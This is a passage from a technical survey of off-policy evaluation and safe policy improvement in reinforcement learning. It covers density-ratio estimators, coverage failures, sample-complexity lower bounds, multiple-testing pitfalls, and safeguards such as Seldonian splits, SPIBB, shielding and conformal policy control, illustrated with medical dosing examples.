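The most informative test function is Q, the new policy's expected discounted reward after a given pair. On average, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) equals the reward r, so L(w, Q) = J(π) − E_D[w × r], which is the error of the performance estimate. If Q is one of the test functions or a weighted average of them, the error is therefore at most the largest value of |L(w, f)| over the set. Uehara and colleagues point out that w need not be the true ratio. If Q were the only test function, a suitable constant would give the right answer.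 But an analyst needs the ratio only when Q is unknown, and it is then hard to tell whether the set contains Q.

According to Chen and colleagues, later work showed that DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE all solve versions of the same linear program and differ mainly in how they regularise it.

### Confidence intervals from CoinDICE

A safety guarantee needs a lower bound, and these methods give only a single estimate. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) extends the density-ratio approach to compute an interval. An ordinary average gives each of n logged transitions the weight 1/n. CoinDICE allows any set of weights within a distance of ξ/n from these equal weights. For each set, it estimates the new policy's performance subject to the flow equation, which it enforces through a chosen set of test functions. The lowest and highest estimates are the ends of the interval. This resembles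 a bootstrap, but it requires two optimisations rather than one for each resampled log.

For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84. The probability that the interval contains the true value approaches 95% as the log grows, so the guarantee is only approximate for any finite log, as with a t-test. The proof also assumes that transitions are independent, but consecutive decisions about one patient are not. Dai and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems in which the influence of past states fades quickly.

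They prove a bound for finite logs, but it is very conservative. Even with the simplest class of functions and 10,000 transitions, the theorem requires a ξ of about 430 for 95% confidence, ignoring its other constants. A ξ that large makes the interval roughly ten times as wide. All their experiments use the approximate version.

In one experiment, on a grid of slippery ice, the logging policy was worth 0.24 and the new policy 0.74. Over 200 simulated logs for each setting, CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than intervals based on importance sampling, and the fraction that contained the true value was closer to the intended level. On the robot arm, with 25 trajectories of 100 steps, this fraction fell short of the intended level. The "true value" in that test was the median estimate from many networks trained on off-policy data rather than the policy's measured performance, so the test could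 not detect an error that all the networks shared.

### AVG-DICE and its sensitivity to settings

*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan et al., 2025) estimates the density ratio by averaging trajectory weights instead of training the two competing networks. For each logged visit to a state, it multiplies the action ratios up to that point and discounts the product by γᵗ, then averages these values over all visits to that state. Multiplying the average by 1 − γ and by the average trajectory length gives an estimate that converges to the true density ratio. When there are too many states to average separately, the method trains a network by ordinary regression to predict the discounted product from the state.

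This makes training simpler, but it brings back the logging probabilities and the products of action ratios. If the analyst averages each state separately and the reward depends only on the state, the performance estimate equals the one from discounted per-decision importance sampling, because grouping the terms by state does not change their sum. Any improvement must therefore come from the regression, which smooths the noisy products across similar states. Discounting also helps, but with γ = 0.95 it stops the second moment from growing only if the one-step second moment is below 1/0.95², or 1.108. Even the cautious policy from the previous section, which took action B a fifth of the time, exceeds this limit, with a one-step second moment of 1.111.

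Che and colleagues compared AVG-DICE with other methods on simulated control tasks, using logs from a noisier version of the new policy and a discount factor of 0.95. AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks. Most of the earlier density-ratio methods did worse than off-policy temporal-difference learning, which fits a value function to the logged transitions without correcting for the state distribution. Only SR-DICE did about as well. This is a poor result for methods designed to correct that distribution, but the earlier methods were run with their published settings, while Che and colleagues tuned AVG-DICE for the test conditions.

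AVG-DICE lost its lead when the discount factor changed, doing worse than both temporal-difference learning and SR-DICE on a simulated walking robot. It was also less reliable on very long trajectories. Che and colleagues recommend retuning it for each discount factor, but they chose their settings by comparing estimates with the policy's true performance, which a hospital would not know.

### What the density ratio gives up

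The density ratio avoids the horizon problem only when many different histories lead to the same states and the recorded state contains everything about those histories that affects what happens next. In the previous section's 10-decision example, the return could depend on whether a trajectory contained seven or more B's. The ratio cannot correct for the number of B's unless the state includes it. Including it removes the long product, but the ratio for ending with seven or more is about 19,000, and the log still has almost no examples of such trajectories.

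Long-run averages also approximate a short episode well only if the system settles quickly. In the two-state example, a patient who starts in N has a 30% chance of being in U after one decision, 37.5% after two and 39.4% after three, which is already close to the long-run figure of 40%. The probability of a complication that develops over weeks would not settle within the 28 decisions of an average insulin episode.

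Even a perfect density ratio does not give the probability that a trajectory ever contains a harmful event. As with the average number of low readings per episode, the same share of time in U can come from many patients who enter U briefly or from a few who stay there. Chen and colleagues note that the approach yields long-run averages, not the probability of reaching a state within a fixed number of steps.

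A developer can partly avoid this by adding a marker to the state that shows whether the event has already happened, and counting only first occurrences. But with γ = 0.95, an event 28 steps into an episode counts only 24% as much as one at the start, so the result understates late harm. Estimating a separate ratio for each step makes discounting unnecessary, but leaves far fewer records for each ratio.

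## When do density-ratio methods fail, and can the failure be detected?

A density-ratio estimate can go wrong in four ways. The logging policy may never do something that the new policy does, or may do it too rarely. The functions that the algorithm searches over may not include the right ratio or value, or they may include it but the algorithm doesn't find it. A larger log helps with only some of these problems, and some can't be detected from the log.

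### Missing and thin coverage

Chen and colleagues divide coverage problems into three levels.

| Level | Problem | Density ratio | Does a larger log help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing coverage | The new policy reaches something that the logging policy never reaches | Does not exist | No |
| 2. Thin coverage | The logging policy reaches everything, but some of it extremely rarely | Exists but has no upper limit | Yes, sometimes slowly |
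| 3. Singular trajectories | The two policies' trajectories lie on sets that do not overlap | Does not exist | No |

Coverage is missing in the earlier example, where the new policy takes action B 30% of the time and the logging policy never tries it. The ratio for B would be 0.3 divided by 0, and a larger log would only contain more A's. Even a small gap can affect many trajectories if they are long. If 1% of a new policy's decisions are actions that the logging policy never takes, then 25% of its 28-step trajectories contain at least one such action, and so do 63% of its 100-step trajectories. Chen and colleagues show that the ratio does not exist when there is a single gap. They also conclude that the gap makes the two policies' trajectories mutually singular, which would mean that they have none in common. This conclusion is too strong, because the other 75% of the 28-step trajectories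 can still appear in the log.

As an example of thin coverage, suppose a patient's severity s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the new policy gives everyone a drug. If clinicians give the drug with probability √s, the ratio 1/√s is unbounded, but its second moment is only 2. If they give it with probability s², the ratio is 1/s² and its second moment is infinite.

Chen and colleagues report a result by Mehrabi and Wager on estimating long-run averages. If the density ratio has a finite second moment, a doubly robust estimate with truncated ratios converges at the usual rate, so four times as much data halves the error. If the second moment is infinite, the estimate still approaches the truth, but more slowly. No method can improve on that slower rate in the worst case if the analyst assumes only that the influence of the system's past fades over time.

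Simple reweighting of single decisions shows where the slower rate comes from. In the s² case, truncating the ratio at c lowers the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√c, while the standard error is proportional to c^(1/4)/√n. The best c grows as n^(2/3) and leaves an error proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Singular trajectories arise with continuous quantities. If a dosing formula outputs an exact drip rate and clinicians' rates vary continuously, the probability that a clinician picks exactly the formula's rate is zero, however close the logged rates come. An analyst can add a little noise to the formula's output, but is then evaluating a different policy.

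A finite log cannot show whether an unseen action is impossible or just rare. If the action appears in none of 10,000 relevant records, its probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.03% (the upper bound with 95% confidence). To find out which kind of action it is, the analyst has to ask how clinicians made their decisions. Truncation makes the estimate look stable in both cases, but a larger log can eventually correct the estimate only if the action is rare.

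### Unsuitable functions and unstable training

In the two-state example, a patient is unstable 10% of the time under the logging policy and 40% under the new one. The algorithm can reject a wrong ratio only if some test function reveals the mismatch in the flow equation. If the only test function is a constant, the algorithm checks only the sum of the mismatches over all states. That sum is always zero, because the total flow into all states equals the total time spent in them, so every ratio passes. A ratio of 1 everywhere also has the required average of 1, so the algorithm can estimate 10% for the new policy instead of 40%. It can make the same error if the network that represents the ratio has no input that distinguishes the two states. More data does not correct the error in either case.

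Training can fail even with suitable functions. In the one-state example from Zhang and colleagues, GenDICE can stop at ratios of 0 because it represents each ratio as a square, z². The slope of z² is 2z, which is zero at z = 0, so gradient descent does not move z away from 0.

Their experiments showed milder problems. On a chain of 13 states with known ratios, GradientDICE ended with a lower error than GenDICE at four of six discount factors when using a table with an entry for each state-action pair, and at five of six when using linear functions. Its error also fluctuated less in every case. DualDICE did best at a discount factor of γ = 0.1 but is unstable at high γ. On a simulated robot arm, GenDICE and GradientDICE ended with similar errors. As with AVG-DICE, these results depend on settings tuned against the true answers.

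### Good features can still require exponentially many records

An analyst might try to fill gaps in the log with a model that predicts future reward. If the model describes each state and action by d features, data from some states also inform its predictions in others. In ordinary regression, this works well if the true relation is linear in the features and the data vary in every feature direction.

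*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to evaluate a policy over a sequence of H decisions, even if the expected future reward is linear in the features for *every* policy and the log covers all d feature directions equally.

In the eight-feature version of their example, each step has four ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 leads from any state to the next step's special state, and action 2 leads from an ordinary state to its counterpart at the next step. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions, but never a special state. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features under action 1. Since value is linear in the features and the four ordinary states have equal values under action 1, the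 special state must have twice the value of one ordinary state under action 1.

At the last step, an ordinary state pays +1 or −1. In one environment the two are equally likely, no other state pays anything, and the special state at the start is worth 0. In the other environment the payment averages 2^(−H). The value doubles at each step back to the start, where the special state is worth 1. (The special states pay small rewards that make up the difference, but these are not in the log.)

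Telling the environments apart over 10 steps requires distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands on +1 50.05% of the time. This takes on the order of 4¹⁰ records, or about a million. For 28 steps it takes about 7 × 10¹⁶. Estimation errors double in the same way as values. All the ordinary states lead to the same special state, so they share the error in its estimated value, and the features double that error one step earlier.

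### Bounded density ratios are not enough

In that example, the new policy visits states that are missing from the log, so the density ratio does not exist. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, give an example in which coverage is good, with density ratios of at most 16 for every policy. The analyst also knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. Even so, the number of records needed to choose a good policy grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

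At the start, action 1 leads to a known reward and action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states. States in this group lead to X (worth 1) with probability α and otherwise to Y (worth 0). The remaining intermediate states lead to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. No policy can reach them, but the log includes them. The analyst has to decide between two possible worlds, shown here without discounting.

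| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The logged moves have the same proportions in both worlds, but action 2 is the right choice in only one of them. The reward in Z differs between the worlds, but the log never includes it. The analyst can make progress only by finding two records of the same intermediate state, for example one where action 2 leads to that state and another where that state leads to X. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient are enough to define a trillion states. With that many intermediate states, a log of 100,000 separate transitions has less than a 1% chance of containing the same intermediate state twice.

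Knowing the density ratio would solve the problem, because the ratio is zero outside the hidden group. But each possible group has its own ratio, and there are an enormous number of possible groups. Earlier guarantees for density-ratio methods assume that a given set of functions includes the correct ratio, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the data required grows with the complexity of that set.

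In a second version of the example, policies produce all the logged states, so the log contains no unreachable states, which may seem artificial. The required number of records then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the density-ratio limit or the effective horizon.

### What stronger assumptions restore

Many methods estimate values backwards from the last step. At each step they fit a function to a target, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The set of functions they choose from may include the true value function but not the targets that arise when the estimate for the next state is slightly wrong. *Bellman completeness* rules this out by requiring that, for every function f in the set, the set also contains the immediate reward plus the average of f at the next state, with the new policy choosing the action there.

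The doubling example violates this condition. If v is the estimated value of the next special state, the target is v for an ordinary state under action 1 and v + R for the special state, where R is the special state's reward. A linear function of the features can fit both targets only if the second is exactly twice the first, which means v = R. This is the correct value of v, so any error in v makes the targets impossible to fit. With Bellman completeness and good feature coverage, the number of records needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features.

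A small difference between the policies also helps. Let Cₕ be the factor by which the logged features at step h must be scaled up to cover the features that would occur there under the new policy. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that contains the product of all the Cₕ. Over 28 steps, this product is about 14 if each Cₕ is 1.1, but about 270 million if each is 2.

Bellman completeness is difficult to ensure because adding functions to a set can destroy it. A larger neural network can represent more value functions, but it also has to represent more targets. Che (2025) explains this in *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory*, which collects results on the conditions for learning a near-optimal policy. The table shows some of these results and adds a more recent one in the last row. "Yes" means the number of records needed is polynomial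 and does not depend on the number of states.

| What the functions can represent | What the log covers | Form of the log | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's value | Every feature direction | Separate transitions | No |
| Every policy's value | Every policy's states and actions | Separate transitions | No |
| Every policy's value (linear) | Every policy's states and actions | Whole trajectories | Yes |
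| All Bellman targets | Every policy's states and actions | Separate transitions | Yes |
| The best policy's value and all Bellman targets | Only the best policy's states and actions | Either | No |

Whole trajectories help because they show which states follow from which decisions, but the number required can be enormous even when it grows only polynomially. With 28 decisions, 10 features, density ratios of up to 16 and a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula behind the third row gives about 10¹⁸ trajectories, ignoring constant factors.

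The last row comes from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026). In its example, the analyst first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better action leads through a large hidden group of states to a final state where the only logged action earns 1. The other leads through a different hidden group to a final state where the logged action earns 0, one untried action earns 1 and another earns −2. The best achievable future reward is 1 either way, so knowing the best policy's value does not reveal which action leads where. With Δ = 0.01, the analyst needs on the order of 10,000 records to find the better first action from its rewards, unless hidden states repeat sooner. Until then, an analyst who guesses the first action and takes the logged action at the end loses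 about 0.5 on average.

For evaluating a given policy with a linear value function, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, offer a measure of coverage that applies with or without Bellman completeness. They study LSTDQ, a standard method that finds the value function by solving a system of linear equations estimated from the log. To compute their measure, the analyst first fits the linear rule B that best predicts the next features from the current ones under the new policy. Starting from the average features at the first decision, the analyst applies B repeatedly and takes the discounted average of the results, which gives a vector μ. Then

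C = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log and φ is the list of features. In a large log, the error of the estimated return is at most proportional to √(C ln(1/δ)/n). If every state-action pair has its own feature, C is the second moment of the density ratio, which was 3.1 in the two-state example.

The measure also explains the doubling example. A special state's features are half the sum of four ordinary states' features, and each of those four states leads to a special state, so the linear rule predicts that the features double at every step. C grows with these predicted features even though the real features do not grow. Under Bellman completeness the predictions are exact, so this cannot happen.

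An analyst can compute a version of C from the log. A very large value is a clear warning, but a small value is reassuring only if the true value function is linear in the features, which C does not measure.

### What an analyst can check from the log

A few very large weights suggest thin coverage, but missing coverage may produce no large weights. In the example with actions A and B, every record has weight 0.7. The average is more informative here, because correct weights average 1 when coverage is complete. However, self-normalisation and GenDICE's penalty both push the average back to 1, which hides the gap. When coverage is thin, even correct weights often average well below 1 in a particular log, so a low average cannot distinguish thin coverage from missing coverage. Checking the average does detect GenDICE's false solution, in which both ratios are 0.

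Effective sample size reduces the weights to one number and, as the 10-step example showed, can be far too high when the log lacks the most informative trajectories. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested how well effective sample size predicts errors in single-decision problems, where the new policy treats a fixed fraction of people, those with the highest scores. The tests used five datasets with simulated logging policies, and no weight could exceed 50.

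Coverage can be poor even when the logging policy and the new policy rank people by the same score. Suppose the logging policy treats everyone above the average score and the new policy treats only the top tenth. The new policy leaves people between the two cutoffs untreated, but the more strictly the logging policy follows its rule, the fewer records show such people going untreated. In Li's tests, the effective sample size fell to 6% of the log under a strict rule of this kind, compared with 96% when the two cutoffs matched.

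Across different logging policies, effective sample size ranked the risk of a large error fairly well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was weak at ranking candidate policies on a single log, the comparison a developer usually has to make. The best cutoff in one set of tests did not carry over to another, so there is no standard effective sample size above which an analyst can trust an interval.

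These results used the exact logging probabilities. When Li replaced them with estimates, plain importance sampling failed in between 37% and 63% of test settings, up from 6.3%. With a poor model of the logging probabilities, the score for effective sample size fell to 0.05, so a *high* effective sample size now predicted failure. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed.

The effective sample size can be misleading when the estimated weights are wrong. Suppose a logging policy treats 98% of one group and 2% of another of equal size, and the new policy treats everyone. The correct weights are 1.02 and 50, and the effective sample size is about 4% of the log. A model that cannot distinguish the groups estimates a treatment probability of 50% for everyone, so every treated person has weight 2 and the effective sample size appears to be 50% of the log.

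An analyst can measure the error in the flow equation on data held out from training. This exposes overfitting and many training failures. It can also reveal an action missing from the log if one of the test functions singles out that action, because the new policy sends flow to it while the log records no time spent there. But the check detects only the errors that its test functions pick up, and a constant test function picks up none. Without discounting, the check also misses GenDICE's false solution.

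If the system changes slowly, the ratio can also have a large error even when the flow error is small. Suppose patients switch between two states with probability 0.1% per decision, and so spend half their time in each. An estimate that puts them in one state 90% of the time is wrong by 40 percentage points, but the flow into that state is 89.92%, a mismatch of only 0.08 points. A log of 1,000 transitions would contain about one switch, far too few to detect that mismatch.

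Analysts can also compare several estimators. If the estimates disagree by more than sampling error, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the methods may be more alike than they appear. Amortila and colleagues point out that, with linear functions, minimax weight learning, LSTDQ and Bellman residual minimisation (which fits values to their own targets) all give the same estimate, so agreement among them adds no evidence. Even methods that do differ use the same log, so they can all miss the same untried action or confounding.

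### Intervals when coverage fails

If the log does not determine the new policy's performance, an analyst can still use *partial identification*, which means reporting the range of values consistent with the log and a stated set of assumptions. For example, the insulin data contain no labelled rate changes of more than 5.5 units per hour. Suppose a new policy raises the rate by 8 units per hour in 10% of its decisions, and low readings follow 3% of the others. If the analyst assumes nothing about the large raises, low readings could follow from 2.7% to 12.7% of all decisions.

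A smoothness assumption narrows this range. Suppose low readings follow 12% of 5.5-unit raises, and the risk changes by at most 4 percentage points per unit. The risk after an 8-unit raise is then between 2% and 22%, and the overall rate is between 2.9% and 4.9%. If the analyst also assumes that a larger raise is never safer, the lower bound on the overall rate rises to 3.9%.

Chen and colleagues describe a general method by Khan and colleagues that uses two linear programs to find the highest and lowest values the policy could have, given a limit on how quickly average outcomes can change between similar cases. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower interval is justified without further assumptions. A larger log reduces sampling error but does not narrow the range that remains.

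The limit of 4 points per unit has to come from outside the log. The effects of smaller raises may suggest a value, but if the risk jumps somewhere above 5.5 units, the interval is wrong and the error can't be detected from the log.

These figures also cover only the next reading. If 10% of decisions are unlogged raises, about 95% of 28-decision episodes contain at least one. Without assumptions about what happens after such a raise, the interval for the risk of harm in a whole episode is almost vacuous. The developer can avoid this by capping raises at 5.5 units, which removes the gap in the logged actions but changes the policy being evaluated.

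## How can a policy be chosen from the data without losing the guarantee?

A developer might make many changes to a dosing policy, such as capping large raises, and each version has its own lower confidence bound. A 95% bound is valid only if the analyst fixed the policy without looking at the data used to compute the bound. If the developer computes every version's bound from the same log and releases the version with the highest, the true error rate can be much higher than 5%.

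### Many tests on one log

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues describe an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes. Each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, so the algorithm can return a bad policy with probability up to 2δ. With k policies, the limit is kδ. The table shows how quickly this grows if δ = 0.05 and every candidate is worse than current practice.

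| Policies tested | Chance that a bad one passes, if the tests err independently | Upper limit kδ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% |

Tests on the same log usually share some of their errors, which lowers the middle column, but the analyst rarely knows by how much.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return also tends to overstate that policy's return. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true average return as current practice, 0.793, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.858. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest is usually one with a large positive error. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

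The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, tests each of the k policies at level δ/k. This is practical when someone can list the candidates. With Hoeffding's inequality, going from one candidate to a million makes the margin 2.4 times as wide, so keeping the original margin takes 5.6 times as much data. But k has to count every policy the algorithm could have returned. An optimiser that adjusts a neural network's parameters chooses among far too many policies to list, and correcting for every possible setting would again require billions of records.

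### Searching on one part of the log and testing on the rest

Thomas and colleagues instead divide the log in two. One fifth of the trajectories form a search set, which the algorithm can use in any way to choose a single candidate policy. It then uses the other four fifths to compute one lower bound on that candidate's performance, such as the truncated bound. If the bound is at least as high as the performance the user requires, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the current policy stays in place.

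The test trajectories had no influence on the choice of candidate, so the candidate can be treated as a policy fixed in advance. The guarantee holds however many policies the search compared, because only one of them is tested.

The search should look for a policy that will pass, which may not be the one with the highest estimated performance. For each policy, the algorithm uses the search set to predict what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set contains. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

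The truncated bound could certify an improvement from 900 mountain-car trajectories, with 180 used for the search and 720 for the test. With only 50 trajectories, this bound never led to a change of policy. When there are few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the search set but fails the test.

Thomas and colleagues reduce overfitting by keeping the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. They search only for mixtures απ + (1 − α)π₀ and choose α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the search set and checking the result on the rest. If α is 0.5 and π₀ takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. With this restriction, 400 trajectories were enough.

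### What the split does not promise

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, but not what share of the returned policies are bad. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the method with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them, the search finds a candidate that is worse than current care, and 45 of these pass the safety test. In the other 100, the candidate is better, but only 20 pass because the logs are small. Of the 65 hospitals that now have a new policy, 45 have one that is worse than current care, even though only 4.5% of all the hospitals made an error. The truncated bound usually errs far less often than δ, so this example is close to the worst case. Still, passing the test is more reassuring when the search was likely to find a good candidate.

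A developer can also lose the guarantee after the test. If the test returns "no solution found" and the developer adjusts the algorithm and tries again on the same test set, the first result has influenced the second candidate. With five such attempts at δ = 0.05, the error rate could reach 25% or more.

The same issue arises in Daedalus, the version of the method that Thomas and colleagues designed for continuous use. Daedalus runs the best policy it has approved so far, collects more trajectories, then searches and tests again. It empties the test set whenever it approves a new policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test data so that later tests have more trajectories. But those data helped determine which policy ran next, and therefore which data the search used, so the guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy.

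Thomas and colleagues recommend and tested the Daedalus2 variant. On mountain car it wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%, and it made no errors on a small grid task or in a simulation of online advertising. The results suggest that reusing test data did little harm in these tasks, although the advertising results come from only ten trials.

The split also works for goals other than a high return, such as the user-defined limits on harm that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues study. They call algorithms with this kind of guarantee *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. With several constraints, the algorithm can divide δ among them, because there is still only one candidate and the number of constraints is known. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lists later versions that enforce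 definitions of fairness, forecast changes in the environment, or allow for a different mix of people after release.

### Stable selection without a fixed split

Splitting the data leaves less for both selection and testing. If the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, the best policy on one part may also look mediocre on the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records for both selection and testing, but makes the selection depend very little on any single record.

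SNPL ("safe noisy policy learning") requires the selection to be *ε-stable*, a condition from research on data privacy. If one record changes, the probability of any given selection may change by a factor of at most e^ε. SNPL computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds random noise to it, and compares the result with a noisy threshold. Policies that pass go on a shortlist. SNPL then recomputes the bounds for the shortlist without noise, at a stricter error level, and returns the policy with the best estimated outcome among those that still pass. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy.

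The stricter level compensates for the data's remaining influence on the selection. With Cho and colleagues' settings, an analyst who wants a 10% overall error rate must run the final tests at about 8.1%. In return, the correction for multiple testing covers only the shortlist. Their main experiment had 2,949 candidates and a shortlist of up to ten, which makes the main part of the margin about 28% narrower than it would be with a Bonferroni correction for all the candidates.

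The data came from a technology company's randomised trial of text messages. A policy determines who gets messages, and a new policy had to keep at least as many users as the old one without raising costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds that are valid for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulated runs, compared with 34% for the best competing method, and never returned one that broke a constraint.

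Splits did worse in this experiment and were unreliable in one setting. With 500 records or fewer, approximate bounds, and three quarters of the data used for the search, up to 44% of the returned policies broke a constraint. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the small samples. The figure counts only runs that returned a policy, so it does not by itself show that the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

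SNPL is a poor choice when the differences are easy to detect. In a synthetic test with larger effects and 2,500 candidates, it returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for a Bonferroni correction and 51% for a data split that used a quarter of the data for the search. One likely reason is that SNPL stops searching once the shortlist is full, so it may never reach the best candidates.

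The method also requires a finite list of candidates, known logging probabilities and single decisions rather than sequences. In the company's trial, constructing the 2,949 candidate policies used most of the about 1.2 million records and left roughly 13,000 for selection and testing. SNPL selected and tested policies on the same records, but the study still relied on separate records to design them.

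### Changing the policy only where there are enough records

A different approach restricts the policies that the learner may consider, so that a single bound holds for all of them. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed a well-known version in 2019, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If a pair occurs fewer times than some threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the logging policy did. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling.)

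Suppose clinicians raised the drip rate in 20 of a state's 200 records, kept it the same in 120 and lowered it in 60. With a threshold of 50 records per action, the new policy must still raise the rate in 10% of cases, but it can assign the other 90% to keeping or lowering the rate, whichever looks better. The error bound must hold for all the frequently recorded state-action pairs at once, so that it covers every permitted policy, including the one the optimiser picks.

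The threshold needs to be fairly high. The sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues had 100 clusters of patients and 25 treatments, which makes 2,500 pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bounds for all pairs must hold at once with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.74 for a pair with 10 records, 0.23 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. These margins cover only the immediate reward, and errors about what happens next add to them.

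Counting pairs is practical only when the number of states is manageable. In *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues extend the method to larger problems using policy iteration and Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of actions. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2025) allow changes only at "decision points", the states or regions that appear in the log often enough to support an improvement with high confidence.

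*Pessimistic* methods let the learner consider rare actions but lower their estimated values. Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.80 over 1,000 records and action B has 0.95 over 10 records. Subtracting a 95% Hoeffding margin gives 0.76 for A and 0.56 for B, so a pessimistic learner chooses A. Subtracting the margin counters the optimizer's curse, because the estimates most likely to be high by luck also have the largest margins. If the margins hold for every action at once, the chosen action's lower bound is still valid after selection.

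Many practical algorithms keep the idea but not the guarantee. Conservative Q-learning, a common method for learning from logs, trains a neural network to predict future reward and penalises high predictions for actions outside the data. The developer sets the size of the penalty, and no formula links it to a rate of harm. Sharma and colleagues note in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that methods which only keep the new policy within the range of logged actions also lack guarantees. Even with these methods, common actions in an unusual order can lead a patient into states that are missing from the log, so *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* constrains the states as well as the actions.

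### Shielded policy improvement

Safe policy improvement assumes that the baseline is safe, so a policy that stays close to a dangerous baseline may be dangerous too. Galesloot and colleagues combine safe policy improvement with a *shield*, a filter that allows only actions that are provably safe under a model of the environment. Someone usually has to supply that model, but they build their shield from the log and a list of safe and unsafe states, and apply it while the algorithm improves the policy. The resulting policy is safe with high probability.

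A one-step example shows how a log can support such a filter. If an action was taken 200 times in some state and never led to an unsafe state, the 95% upper bound on its risk is 1.5%. If it was taken only 20 times, also without leading to an unsafe state, the bound is 13.9%. A shield with a 5% limit would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second. A real shield must also account for danger several steps ahead and correct for checking many actions.

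In the experiments, shielded policies did better than unshielded ones both on average and in the worst cases. The advantage was greatest when there was little data, plausibly because the list of unsafe states supplies information that a small log lacks. The guarantee depends on that list being correct.

### Conformal policy control

SPIBB and shielding restrict the learner during training. Prinster and colleagues instead start with a policy already trained by any method, and limit how far it may depart from a safe policy when it runs. The user sets a tolerance α for the average loss, such as a 6% rate of harm, and the method uses data from the safe policy to calculate how much departure is acceptable.

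Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the new one. For a cap β, the method runs a compromise between them:

π_β(a | x) = min( π(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ) / ψ

Here x is the context, the information available for the decision, and ψ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before rescaling, the formula caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy π₀. If β is very small, the cap applies to every action and the result is π₀, while a large enough β leaves π unchanged.

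Suppose the safe policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy takes them with 10%, 40% and 50%. The actions cause harm in 2%, 5% and 30% of cases, respectively.

| Cap β | Action A | Action B | Action C | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 8.7% |
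| 50 (new policy) | 10% | 40% | 50% | 17.2% |

Rescaling can push the final ratio above β. For example, when β is 2, the compromise policy takes actions B and C 6.7 times as often as the safe policy does.

The analyst cannot see the last column and has to estimate it from *calibration data*, which are records of the safe policy's actions and losses that were not used to train the new policy. Starting with the smallest β, the algorithm gives each record the importance weight π_β/π₀. It then adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to represent the next, unknown case. If the weighted average loss is at most α, the algorithm tries a slightly larger β. It stops at the first failure and uses the last β that passed.

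Suppose the tolerance is 6% and 1,000 calibration records happen to match the true rates of harm. At β = 2, the imaginary record raises the estimate from 5.7% to 6.3%, so this cap fails, and the search ends at about 1.6. With 5,000 records, the search would end at about 2.4. An analyst who knew the true rates could set the cap at 2.7.

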